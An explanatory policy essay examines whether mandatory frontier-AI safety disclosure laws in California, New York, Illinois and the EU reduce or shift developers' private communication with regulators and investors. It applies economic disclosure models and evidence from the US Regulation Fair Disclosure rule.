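# Does mandatory AI safety disclosure reduce private communication with regulators and investors, or move it?

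## What AI developers must disclose, and the private channels beside it

Mandatory AI safety disclosure requires companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public, the government or both how they assess and control severe risks. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted a third in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act also places safety duties on these companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how companies can meet them.

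AI developers were talking to governments and investors before any of the disclosure laws existed. Their staff brief officials, give government testers access to unreleased models, lobby legislators and answer investors' questions. Such an exchange is a private channel when nobody publishes its content. Once the law requires disclosure, developers may communicate less privately, or they may continue the same conversations somewhere else.

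Mandatory disclosure could either reduce or increase private communication. An official who can read a developer's risk thresholds on its website has less reason to call, but may also have better questions after reading them and call more often. The developer's lawyers may advise everyone to say less, for fear that a candid remark will contradict the published document. Disclosure laws can also create private communication directly, because much of what they require goes to government in confidence.

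### What the laws require

The three American states have worked from much the same text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties. The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The statute protects public safety and gives investors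 as such no information beyond what is public.

New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same pattern and is the first state law to add a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). John Bailey defends this shared approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

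The European AI Act sets its threshold for safety duties at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the European AI Office can grant waivers (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta has, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen wrote that enforcement would begin in August 2026.

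Together the four regimes require ten kinds of document.

| Item | Where | Recipient | Timing | Public or confidential | Looks ahead or back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: risk thresholds, planned safeguards, security, internal governance | California, New York, Illinois (from 2028) | Everyone, on the developer's website | Review at least yearly; material changes within 30 days, with a justification | Public, with redactions | Ahead |
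| Safety and Security Framework, with forecasts of when models will pass the next risk tier | EU Code | AI Office | Within five business days of the developer confirming it | Confidential, unredacted | Ahead |
| Transparency report: intended uses, risk assessments and their results, role of outside evaluators | California, New York, Illinois | Everyone, on the developer's website | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Public, with redactions | Mostly back |
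| Model report: risks, safeguards, past and expected use of one model | EU Code | AI Office | Around market release | Confidential | Both |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments from the developer's own internal use of its models | California, New York, Illinois | State agency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential | Both |
| Critical safety incident | California, New York, Illinois | State agency; in Illinois also the attorney general | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Confidential | Back |
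| Serious incident | EU Code | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolution | Confidential | Back |
| Independent audit of compliance | Illinois (from 2028) | Everyone; also the state agency and attorney general | Yearly; publication within 30 days of the developer receiving the report | Public, with redactions | Back |
| Statement of ownership and contact persons | New York, Illinois (from 2027) | State agency | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois, sooner after a material change | Agency publishes a list of filers without the contacts | Back |
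| Technical documentation of the model | EU Code | AI Office and companies that build on the model | On request | No general duty to publish | Back |

The technical file in the last row comes from the Code's separate transparency chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises.

A forward-looking disclosure is a statement about what a firm expects or plans, such as a forecast, a risk threshold, or a safeguard it will add when a model crosses that threshold. Incident reports and test results describe what has already happened. An outsider who reads a threshold still has to guess when the developer will reach it and whether the promised safeguard will be ready, and a private conversation can help with both guesses. The state laws reduce the guesswork a little by making the published framework binding. A large developer that departs from it risks a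 fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois.

Only the European Code requires the most sensitive forecasts. A developer must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has yet reached. It must include its assumptions and uncertainties, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Investors would presumably like to see the estimate, but it goes to the AI Office, under the confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the AI Act. The Code's recitals treat information about future business as subject to change. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires it.

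In California, theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition. For Europe, Kodama and Chen list the exfiltration of weights among the cybersecurity breaches that a signatory must report within five days. If a theft hurt nobody, a signatory would therefore have to report it to the AI Office, but SB 53's incident rule would let it choose whether to tell California officials.

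The public receives even less information. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and quarterly summaries from public-records requests. In place of the incident reports, the public can expect yearly anonymised and aggregated accounts, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosing such reports might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

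### The channels that remain open

None of this stops a developer from talking. The three state statutes contain no ban on telling an investor or an official more than the public gets, and no duty to log a meeting. Five private channels matter most:

- Voluntary government testing, in which officials examine a model or its safeguards, often before release. The White House has a framework for such access that it has declined to publish, a choice that De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises.
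- Briefings and informal negotiations with officials. Talks of this kind ended federal restrictions on new Anthropic and OpenAI models within weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.
- Lobbying. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal AI law in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Anyone can read the blueprint.
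- Meetings with investors and analysts, which carry more weight now that AI companies have begun to sell shares to the public.
- Work with outside evaluators, private organisations such as METR that test models and check developers' safety claims.

The disclosure laws also create channels of their own. New York and Illinois require each large developer to name three people to handle government inquiries. In New York, a developer that wants to depart from the quarterly schedule for its risk summaries must reach agreement with the state office. Under the Illinois law, the auditor can see unredacted material, although the developer may require that the review take place on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The state receives the redacted audit report. The auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, may therefore be the best-informed outsider in Illinois, though a rule forbids tying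 its fee to its findings.

Informal contact is even harder to trace. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, advised California on how to implement SB 53. One of its writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. There is nothing improper in these moves, but former colleagues can exchange information in ways that a register would not count as a meeting.

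### Four kinds of rule

Debates about transparency tend to run together rules that act on private channels in quite different ways.

A duty to publish information, such as the framework that the state laws require, adds to what everyone knows. Private conversation stays legal, and a developer may still say more in a meeting than on its website.

A ban on selective disclosure prohibits firms from giving information to some investors or analysts before, or instead of, the public. The best-known example is Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US securities rule. A firm can comply by publishing what it used to say privately or by no longer sharing it with anyone.

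Rules that require meetings to be disclosed, such as those for lobbying registers, reveal who met whom and perhaps on what subject, but what they said remains private.

The law can require AI developers to communicate privately with government through what may be called a confidential report, a document that they must send to a public body and that the law shields from publication. California's quarterly summaries are an example.

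The state AI laws combine duties to publish with duties to report in confidence. They neither ban selective disclosure nor require a register of meetings, so evidence about those rules can be applied to AI only with care. If private communication largely stopped after a ban on selective disclosure, the ban would be the likely cause, and SB 53 has no such ban. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The text does not limit this prohibition to published documents, so it could also cover private briefings, and a cautious lawyer might assume that it does.

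### Which information should go to whom

In 2024, before any state had a law dividing public from confidential reports, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report safety-critical information to recipients in government, industry and civil society. They expected this reporting to help developers manage risks better and policymakers write better-targeted rules.

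Developers increasingly use their strongest models inside the company to write code, generate training data and do AI research. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risk this creates, and the European Code requires model reports to describe such use, but neither specifies which facts a developer must give. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates under four headings: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards surround them, and who governs their use. For developers that will supply only a few items, the paper prioritises four: the worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.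 The paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a high-level or redacted account, and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the detail through secure channels. For example, the share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models helps outsiders judge how fast AI research is being automated, but a sudden rise could push competitors to speed up too. The researchers would publish a coarse summary where possible and otherwise share the figure under a non-disclosure agreement or in a confidential report. For model lineage, they suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

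The plan is designed so that developers disclose more privately than publicly. Whether it would work depends on whether developers are more forthcoming when they expect confidentiality, which Charnock and colleagues argue but do not test. They concede that confidentiality does not stop a regulator from disliking what it reads, so a developer with weak safeguards still has a reason to hold back. They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

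### Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Once a disclosure duty is in force, private communication can change in four ways.

- *Replacement*: public disclosure takes over what people used to say privately, and private exchange falls. An official who used to telephone a developer about its threshold for bioweapons risk reads the threshold in the published framework and stops calling.
- *Displacement*: private exchange continues but moves to another channel, form or recipient. A developer stops sending written risk estimates to a state agency and gives them by telephone to White House staff.
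- *Complementarity*: public disclosure makes private exchange more valuable, and there is more of it. Investors read in a framework that the next risk tier would delay a product's release, and ask for meetings to learn how close the company is.
- *Chilling*: information stops flowing privately and nobody publishes it either. A safety team stops telling government testers about its near misses because the company's lawyers fear a conflict with the published framework.

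The people who designed these regimes do not all expect disclosure to affect private communication in the same way. European Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen warn companies outside an approved code that they may face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. This reasoning treats disclosure as a replacement for private communication, since a standard report makes many separate questions unnecessary. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a system in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies then verify their claims. Verifying a claim usually means going back to the company that made it, which points towards complementarity. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility of a chilling effect, in which pressure to publish discourages developers from examining their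 own governance too closely in case they find something they would have to disclose. That would be worse than developers withholding information, because the information would never be produced.

Counting meetings before and after a law cannot show on its own whether disclosure reduced private communication or moved it. Suppose a developer held 20 briefings with officials in the year before a law and 8 in the year after. The drop could mean that officials found their answers in the published documents, that the conversations moved to a channel nobody is counting, or that the developer decided to keep quiet. A rise might mean that disclosure prompted better questions, or only that staff now meet to discuss how to fill in the forms. Even an unchanged total could hide a complete change of subject. To distinguish these outcomes, a researcher needs to know what people said in the meetings, whether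 other channels grew, and whether the missing information became public.

Timing causes a second difficulty, because private contact can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the law. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If briefings by affected developers rise from 20 to 26 while briefings by unaffected ones rise from 10 to 14, the estimated effect of the law is (26 − 20) − (14 − 10), or 2 briefings. The other 4 additional briefings would have happened anyway, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. No one can check that assumption directly.

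For AI developers the assumption is hard to defend. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold divides them into two groups, but each has few firms. The larger firms have far more business with government, and the smaller ones still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models. The treatment is also weaker than it looks because, according to the California Legislature's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mainly changed the frameworks' legal force. And SB 53 had been in force for less than six months when the federal restrictions of June 2026 led Anthropic and OpenAI to hold urgent talks with Washington. A count of their contacts for that year would show a surge that had little to do with the California law.

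## Models of how required disclosure affects private communication

Counting meetings cannot distinguish the four outcomes, but theory can help predict when to expect each one. Economists have built models that make such predictions since the early 1980s, mostly with share traders and banks in mind. The models' predictions conflict because they start from different assumptions about what people learn in private and what a firm loses by telling the truth. None of the models is about AI developers, so they need some adapting to apply to AI, and the payoffs in the examples are invented.

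### Publication makes a private enquiry worth less

The argument that required disclosure replaces private communication goes back to a model of a share market in *Information Acquisition in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (Verrecchia, 1982). Each trader decides how much to spend on private research, and also learns for free from the share price, which partly reveals what other traders have found. Traders stop researching when the next piece of information would cost more than it is worth. A published report makes them stop sooner because it gives everyone some of the information they would have paid to discover.

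A public report can reduce how much an investor learns from a private meeting. Suppose she wants to know how many months remain before a developer can release its next model. Her precision is 1 divided by the variance of her estimate, and when sources have independent, normally distributed errors, their precisions add up. If she starts with a precision of 1, a private meeting with a precision of 1 brings her to 2 and cuts the variance from 1 to 1/2. If the company first publishes a report with a precision of 3, she enters the meeting with a precision of 4 and leaves with 5, so the meeting cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/5. That is a reduction of 1/20, a tenth of the reduction without the report. If each unit of variance removed is worth $10,000 to her, the most she would pay for the meeting falls from $5,000 to $500.

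The drop is smaller by other measures. The risk-averse traders these models usually assume care about the proportional gain in precision, which falls from 100% to 25%. They value that gain on a logarithmic scale, so the meeting loses about two-thirds of its value to them.

In 1985, Douglas Diamond applied this reasoning to the company. If a thousand shareholders each pay to learn the same fact, 999 of those payments are wasted, and the company can save them the money by publishing the fact. The European Commission's warning to companies outside an approved code is based on a similar idea about regulators.

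A public report can replace a private meeting only if it contains the information the meeting would have provided. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, review work that separates hard information, which outsiders can easily verify, from soft information, which takes effort to obtain and judgement to assess. A bank's capital ratio is hard information. Supervisors assess the quality of its risk management, which is soft, partly by talking to auditors, risk managers and directors. For an AI developer, the computing power used to train a model is fairly hard information, while whether safety staff could really delay a launch is soft. Publication should therefore end many questions about computing power but leave conversations about the safety staff largely unchanged.

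The market may also be no better informed when there are fewer enquiries. Disclosure improves a market when traders' private information is fixed, but Goldstein and Yang (2017), in *Information Disclosure in Financial Markets*, show that it can crowd out private information when traders choose how much to produce. In their review of whether regulators should publish bank stress tests, Goldstein and Sapra point out that supervisors learn from market prices, and learn less from them once traders have stopped gathering information. They still favour publishing the tests on balance.

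Company managers also consult the share price when they decide what to invest in. According to *Is Silence Golden?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), disclosure does not always crowd out traders' own research in this setting. The effect depends on how what a manager already knows relates to what she hopes to learn. If the two are positively correlated, disclosing what she knows leads traders to collect less information about both. A law that made investors ask fewer questions could therefore give officials, and even the developer, a reason to ask more.

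### Publication can also give people more to talk about

Oliver Kim and Robert Verrecchia made a different prediction in 1994. In their model, some investors are better than others at interpreting a company's announcements. These investors learn more from a new earnings report, so its release increases their advantage over everyone else.

The clearest case is a meeting that reveals only the error in a published figure. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a set of dangerous biology tasks, and an engineer mentions in a meeting that the test set-up understates the score by ten points. A listener who has read the report now knows that the true figure is 50%. Someone who heard the same remark before the report was published would have learned nothing about the model.

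As in the earlier example, the investor starts with a variance of 1 and the report has a precision of 3. Before publication, learning the report's error removes none of her uncertainty. Afterwards, it reduces her variance from 1/4 to zero, because she can subtract the error from the published figure to get the true value. The report therefore raises the value of a meeting that reveals the error from 0 to 1/4, although it cut the value of an ordinary meeting from 1/2 to 1/20.

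A real meeting would explain only part of the error. If it removes half of the error's variance, the value of the meeting first rises and then falls as reports improve:

| Precision of the published report | Variance before the meeting | Variance after the meeting | Value of the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/19 | 0.05 |

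The need for explanation is greatest when a report exists but leaves much unclear, and it shrinks as the report gets very good. In *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition*, Aoyagi finds the same pattern in a full market model, where demand for private information rises and then falls as public information improves. Aoyagi uses the result to explain why a business that sells information might also give some away.

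The hump-shaped relationship between disclosure quality and private communication implies that a rise in meetings after an AI disclosure law is weak evidence of how good the documents are. A vague framework might generate few questions because readers find nothing in it to ask about. A somewhat better one would generate more, and an excellent one fewer again. Researchers who observe only the number of meetings would have trouble telling the worst documents from the best.

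### Speaking to a regulator and investors at once

In both of these arguments, the company tells the truth to anyone it meets. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) examine when it would want to tell the truth. In their model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in and talks to two receivers who do not. Each receiver then chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the state. The talk is cheap, meaning that it costs nothing, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be verified.

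In this example, the sender is a developer that knows whether its safeguards are sound or weak. A regulator will leave the developer alone if it believes the safeguards are sound and step in if it believes they are weak. Investors will pay a high or low price for the developer's shares, depending on what they believe. The developer gains *v* when the regulator believes the truth rather than the opposite, and *w* when investors do. Either value can be negative, and each can differ between sound and weak safeguards.

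In private, the regulator can believe the developer only if *v* is at least zero in both states. If *v* is negative in one state, the developer would lie in that state, and the regulator, knowing this, would ignore whatever the developer said. The same condition applies to *w* in a private meeting with investors. In public, the developer has to tell both audiences the same thing, so only the sum *v* + *w* must be at least zero in each state.

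Suppose *v* is 2 and *w* is 3 when the safeguards are sound. When they are weak, *v* is 1 because the developer would rather have official help than hide the problem, and *w* is −4 because the truth would depress its share price. The developer can then be honest with the regulator in private, since *v* is positive in both cases. In public, *v* and *w* add up to −3 when the safeguards are weak, so the developer has a reason to lie and neither audience can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They give letters of recommendation as another example, since a referee may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

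If the developer needed help badly enough to make *v* equal 5 when its safeguards are weak, the sum would be 1 and its public statement would be honest. Investors could believe this statement because the regulator would hear it too, but they could not have believed the same claim in a private meeting.

Public statements can even work when private ones fail with both audiences. A developer would like investors to think that its new model is powerful and the regulator to think that it is tame. Neither can trust it alone, but the two temptations pull in opposite directions:

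| What the developer gains from being believed | Model is powerful | Model is tame |
|---|---|---|
| By the regulator (*v*) | −3 | 4 |
| By investors (*w*) | 5 | −2 |
| By both, in public (*v* + *w*) | 2 | 2 |

Both sums are positive, so the developer tells the truth in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their own examples are a firm that wants both a high bond rating and low wage demands, and a politician who addresses liberal and conservative voters together.

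That seems a good argument for making developers speak in public, but the model also shows why they might avoid it. Suppose that when the developer reveals nothing, investors assume its AI system is powerful and the regulator assumes it is tame. Silence then earns the developer 5 if the system is powerful and 4 if it is tame, while honesty earns 2 in either case, so the developer prefers to reveal nothing. A duty to publish does not solve the problem by itself, because empty talk is always a possible equilibrium in this model. The developer can publish a long document with no useful information in it, and readers will be right to ignore it.

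The state AI laws go beyond cheap talk, because their fines make lying more expensive. Vagueness is harder to punish.

Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender who can be honest with only one audience to be frank with that audience in private and uninformative to the other, provided that silence would not get the sender what it wants from both. On this reasoning, a company under a law like SB 53 would publish a bland framework and give a frank briefing in private. If the law also required the briefing to be published, the briefing would no longer be frank.

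The classification depends on there being only two states. In that case, Farrell and Gibbons prove that a sender who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, shows that this is no longer guaranteed with three states. Private messages can then convey information even when no public statement is credible. A developer's safety record has many more than three possible states, so a developer that is honest in separate meetings would not necessarily be honest on its website.

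### Publication and the cost of candour

American bank supervisors examine most banks at least once a year and rate them from one (best) to five. The ratings are confidential, although investors would find them useful and could not cheaply duplicate the work. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argues that publishing the results would make the information more expensive to collect.

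A supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank and depends on what the bank hands over. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain that a bank has to deal with the supervisor and, unless the supervisor keeps what it learns confidential, with the market's reaction too.

A simplified inequality captures the argument. A firm with bad news admits it if

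*c* + *m* ≤ *p* × *F*

where *c* is the cost of the regulator's intervention, *m* is the cost of the market reaction, *p* is the probability that the regulator detects concealment, and *F* is the penalty if it does. Let *c* be 2 and *F* be 10. If the report stays confidential, *m* is zero and the firm owns up as long as *p* is at least 0.2. If the regulator publishes the report and *m* is 3, *p* must be at least 0.5. The regulator now has to catch concealment two and a half times as often, which takes more examiners, or else put up with worse information. Firms with good news have no such reason to hold back, so publication silences the very firms that the regulator most needs to hear from.

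For an AI developer, *m* would include more than the effect on the share price. An admission might also encourage lawsuits or help competitors, an effect that Wang tested among companies subject to Regulation Fair Disclosure. The fines in the state AI laws are small by comparison. If California's maximum fine of $1 million were the only penalty for concealment, a developer would have no financial reason to admit something that would cost it $2 million, even if detection were certain (*p* = 1). Lawsuits and lost trust add to the penalty, but the confidentiality of incident reports probably still does more than the fine to encourage candour, because it reduces what a developer loses by admitting a problem.

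Prescott's second argument is that letting banks publish their own ratings amounts to making them all publish. If five banks are rated from one (best) to five and none reveals its rating, investors treat each as an average bank, a three. The banks rated one and two gain by revealing their ratings. The remaining banks then average four, so the bank rated three reveals its rating too. That raises the average to 4.5, and the bank rated four follows. Investors can then infer the last bank's rating from its silence. Since every bank can foresee this, a weak bank has as much reason to mislead its examiner as it would if the supervisor published the ratings. US law therefore forbids banks to reveal them.

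The state AI laws do not stop a developer from publishing its own confidential reports, so in principle the same unravelling could start with the quarterly risk summaries. The effect would probably be weaker, because the argument holds only if reports cannot be faked. A developer writes its own summary, so a favourable one is weaker evidence than a good bank rating, which comes from the bank's supervisor.

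Prescott and Slivinski accept publication in some cases. In 2009, US supervisors tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a continued severe economic shock. The test was meant to restore investors' confidence, which it could not have done if supervisors had kept the results secret.

### When outsiders can see the intervention

Prescott assumes that outsiders cannot see what the supervisor does with a bad report. Berlin (2015) drops that assumption in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper. After a stress test, everyone can see whether the regulator has limited a bank's dividend or made it raise capital.

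In Berlin's model, a confidential report is not enough to make a weak bank confess. The regulator also has to let some of the banks that confess operate with too little capital. How many depends on the accuracy of its own risk model. If banks that seem strong never have to raise capital, a weak bank that lies avoids raising it whenever the regulator's model fails to detect the weakness. A regulator whose model works 80% of the time must therefore excuse at least 20% of the banks that confess from raising capital. If the model works only 60% of the time, it must excuse at least 40%.

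When the regulator publishes everything it learns, weak banks never admit to it that they are weak. The regulator then has to investigate every bank, which costs more, and it makes both strong and weak banks raise capital when an investigation finds nothing. Berlin finds that disclosure is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's model is inaccurate. A regulator that seldom catches lies has to treat weak banks so leniently to get them to confess that it is better off without the confession.

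This partly weakens the usual defence of secrecy. If official tests of AI models are still unreliable, Berlin's result suggests that the leniency that comes with confidential candour may outweigh its benefits. The result applies best where the intervention is visible, as the federal restrictions on new Anthropic and OpenAI models were in 2026. A state office that reads a quarterly summary and phones the developer with a question is closer to Prescott's case.

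Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt defend publishing examination ratings on other grounds in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024). They point out that in Prescott's analysis banks already have reason to mislead a supervisor even when what they say stays confidential, so supervisors need penalties whether or not they publish. They also criticize the analysis for leaving out the benefit of market discipline. Where that benefit exists, they would raise the penalties and publish. In the example, raising the penalty *F* from 10 to 25 restores honesty at the old detection rate of 0.2, even with a market reaction of 3.

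Mehran and Spatt also complain that secrecy protects supervisors as well as banks. Examiners put off downgrades for fear of being wrong, sometimes for several quarters. The public learned of Silicon Valley Bank's condition only when it collapsed in 2023, after its supervisors had struggled for more than 18 months. Mehran and Spatt add that a 2024 leak, which showed that 11 of 22 large banks had only a fair rating for operational risk, did not cause a bank run. This is some evidence against the fear of panic, but it has little bearing on Prescott's argument, because a single unexpected leak cannot show how frank banks would be if they knew that every rating would be made public.

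The disagreement depends largely on penalties. In Berlin's model, the worst a regulator can do to a lying bank is make it hold the right amount of capital. If the regulator could punish heavily, it could very easily get banks to be honest, and confidentiality would always be the better policy. Mehran and Spatt also want heavy penalties but reach the opposite conclusion, because they consider what investors could do with the information. Published bank enforcement orders allow some test of these claims, although Hirtle and Kovner caution that the effect of disclosure is difficult to separate from changes in supervision.

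A firm can keep information from a regulator by concealing it or by not producing it. In *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016), a bank can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. The regulator can find the others by monitoring, and the bank responds by producing less information. Close monitoring is still desirable when the bank's private gain from more information is either high enough or low enough, so the problem arises when the gain is intermediate. AI developers have commercial reasons to measure what their models can do, and would keep doing so under any rule. A study of how often staff ignore a safety procedure has less commercial value, and a developer might not commission one if it expected an official to read the result. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about developers that avoid examining their own governance.

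### Moving the conversation

When a firm has a second way to talk to the regulator, bad news moves there from the published report. With *c* = 2, *m* = 3, *F* = 10 and *p* = 0.3 in the earlier inequality, concealment has an expected cost of 3. The firm will not put bad news into a report that the regulator publishes, because that would cost it 5. It will mention the news by telephone, which costs 2, provided the regulator accepts the call as an admission. The regulator is then as well informed as it was under confidentiality, but it has no document to show a colleague, a court or a successor.

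If the regulator insists on a written report, the firm says nothing. Whether mandatory disclosure chills private communication or displaces it can therefore depend on whether an official is willing to take a call.

The models' predictions conflict only when they concern the same piece of information. One law can have several effects at once, depending on what the developer knows and who would hear it.

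| Condition | Predicted outcome | Model | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report contains the same hard facts as the meeting | Replacement | Verrecchia; Diamond | Risk thresholds in a published framework |
| The regulator and investors tempt the firm to lie in opposite directions, and it cannot gain by saying nothing | Replacement, because public statements become more credible than private ones | Farrell and Gibbons | How capable a new model is |
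| The report is informative but imperfect, and the meeting explains its errors | Complementarity | Kim and Verrecchia; Aoyagi | Test scores in a transparency report |
| The firm can be candid with the regulator only in private, and the law publishes its reports but not its calls | Displacement | Farrell and Gibbons; the inequality with a second channel | Weak safeguards that officials could help to fix |
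| The regulator publishes what firms admit, no unpublished channel is open, and detection or penalties are too low | Chilling | Prescott; Berlin | Near misses that caused no reportable harm |
| The regulator can find every internal study, and the firm gains only moderately from making them | Chilling, because the firm produces less information | Leitner and Yilmaz | Studies of whether staff follow safety procedures |

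## Evidence from Regulation Fair Disclosure

Economists have been able to test some of these predictions on the American share market since October 2000, when Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect. Before then, a finance director could warn a favoured analyst that the quarter would disappoint, and the analyst's clients could sell before anyone else knew. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule to replace such private warnings with announcements to everyone at once. Critics replied that it would have a chilling effect and companies would stop telling anyone.

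### What the rule forbids

The rule covers material information, which a reasonable investor would probably regard as significantly changing the total mix of information available. It applies when a senior official, or an employee who regularly deals with investors, gives such information to a securities professional or to a shareholder likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is intentional, the company must publish the information at the same time. If it is unintentional, the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) gives the company until 24 hours after a senior official learns of it or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later.

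Regulation Fair Disclosure made private guidance on earnings especially risky. An executive who privately tells an analyst that profits will be higher than, lower than or even the same as forecast has probably broken the rule.

Regulation Fair Disclosure still allows private meetings. An executive may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if it completes a "mosaic" from which the analyst draws a material conclusion, but may not break a material fact into pieces that seem immaterial. A company may also share material information with its own lawyers and bankers, and with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. The rule doesn't cover conversations with journalists or government agencies, so its effects are direct evidence about communication with investors and analysts but only indirect evidence about communication with regulators.

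The SEC received nearly 6,000 comment letters on its proposal and narrowed the final rule in response to warnings that it would chill communication. It shortened the list of recipients the rule covered and made clear that investors could not sue a company merely for breaking the rule, which left the SEC as the only enforcer.

### Companies that went silent

Wang (2007), in *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation*, studied companies that had guided analysts privately before Regulation Fair Disclosure banned the practice. No public record showed which companies these were, so she developed a measure to identify those that relied more on private guidance. After the ban, roughly half of them stopped giving guidance instead of giving it publicly.

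The companies most likely to stop sharing information had more to lose if competitors learned their plans. They also had a smaller gap between what managers and investors knew, so they had less to gain from explaining themselves. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company gains 3 when analysts understand its prospects and loses 5 if competitors learn the same facts. Private guidance is worth 3 and public guidance is worth −2, so without the private option the company says nothing. If its investors knew less and the gain were 6, public guidance would be worth 1 and the company would publish.

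Wang found that outsiders' information about the silent companies became significantly worse, while companies that switched to public guidance avoided this on average. The estimate of one half depends on how she classified companies. If her measure wrongly counted a company that had never given guidance as a private guider, that company would appear to have gone silent.

The wider literature is more favorable to the rule. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) reviewed it in *Regulation FD* and concluded that the ban had eliminated the advantage that certain investors and analysts enjoyed. Some companies published more, and the average company's information environment did not seem to get worse. However, the total amount of information about small and high-technology companies fell. Technology shares were collapsing when the rule took effect, so the crash may explain some of the decline for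 high-technology companies, but it is a less obvious explanation for small companies in other industries.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of research by Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira, small companies, with an average market value of $71 million, also lost 17% of the analysts who followed them, while large companies gained 7%. Large companies became almost twice as likely to announce earnings news early, but small companies showed no significant increase. The small companies' cost of capital rose as a result. A National Bureau of Economic Research study estimated the cost of lost coverage at about 1.38 percentage points a year.

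Gomes and his co-authors attribute this to one source of information depending on another. The SEC assumed that information companies could no longer share privately would reach the market in other ways, such as public announcements. Analysts' published research was another of these ways, but it had partly relied on private access to companies. An analyst earns little from covering a thinly traded company, and private conversations with its management may have been what made the work worthwhile.

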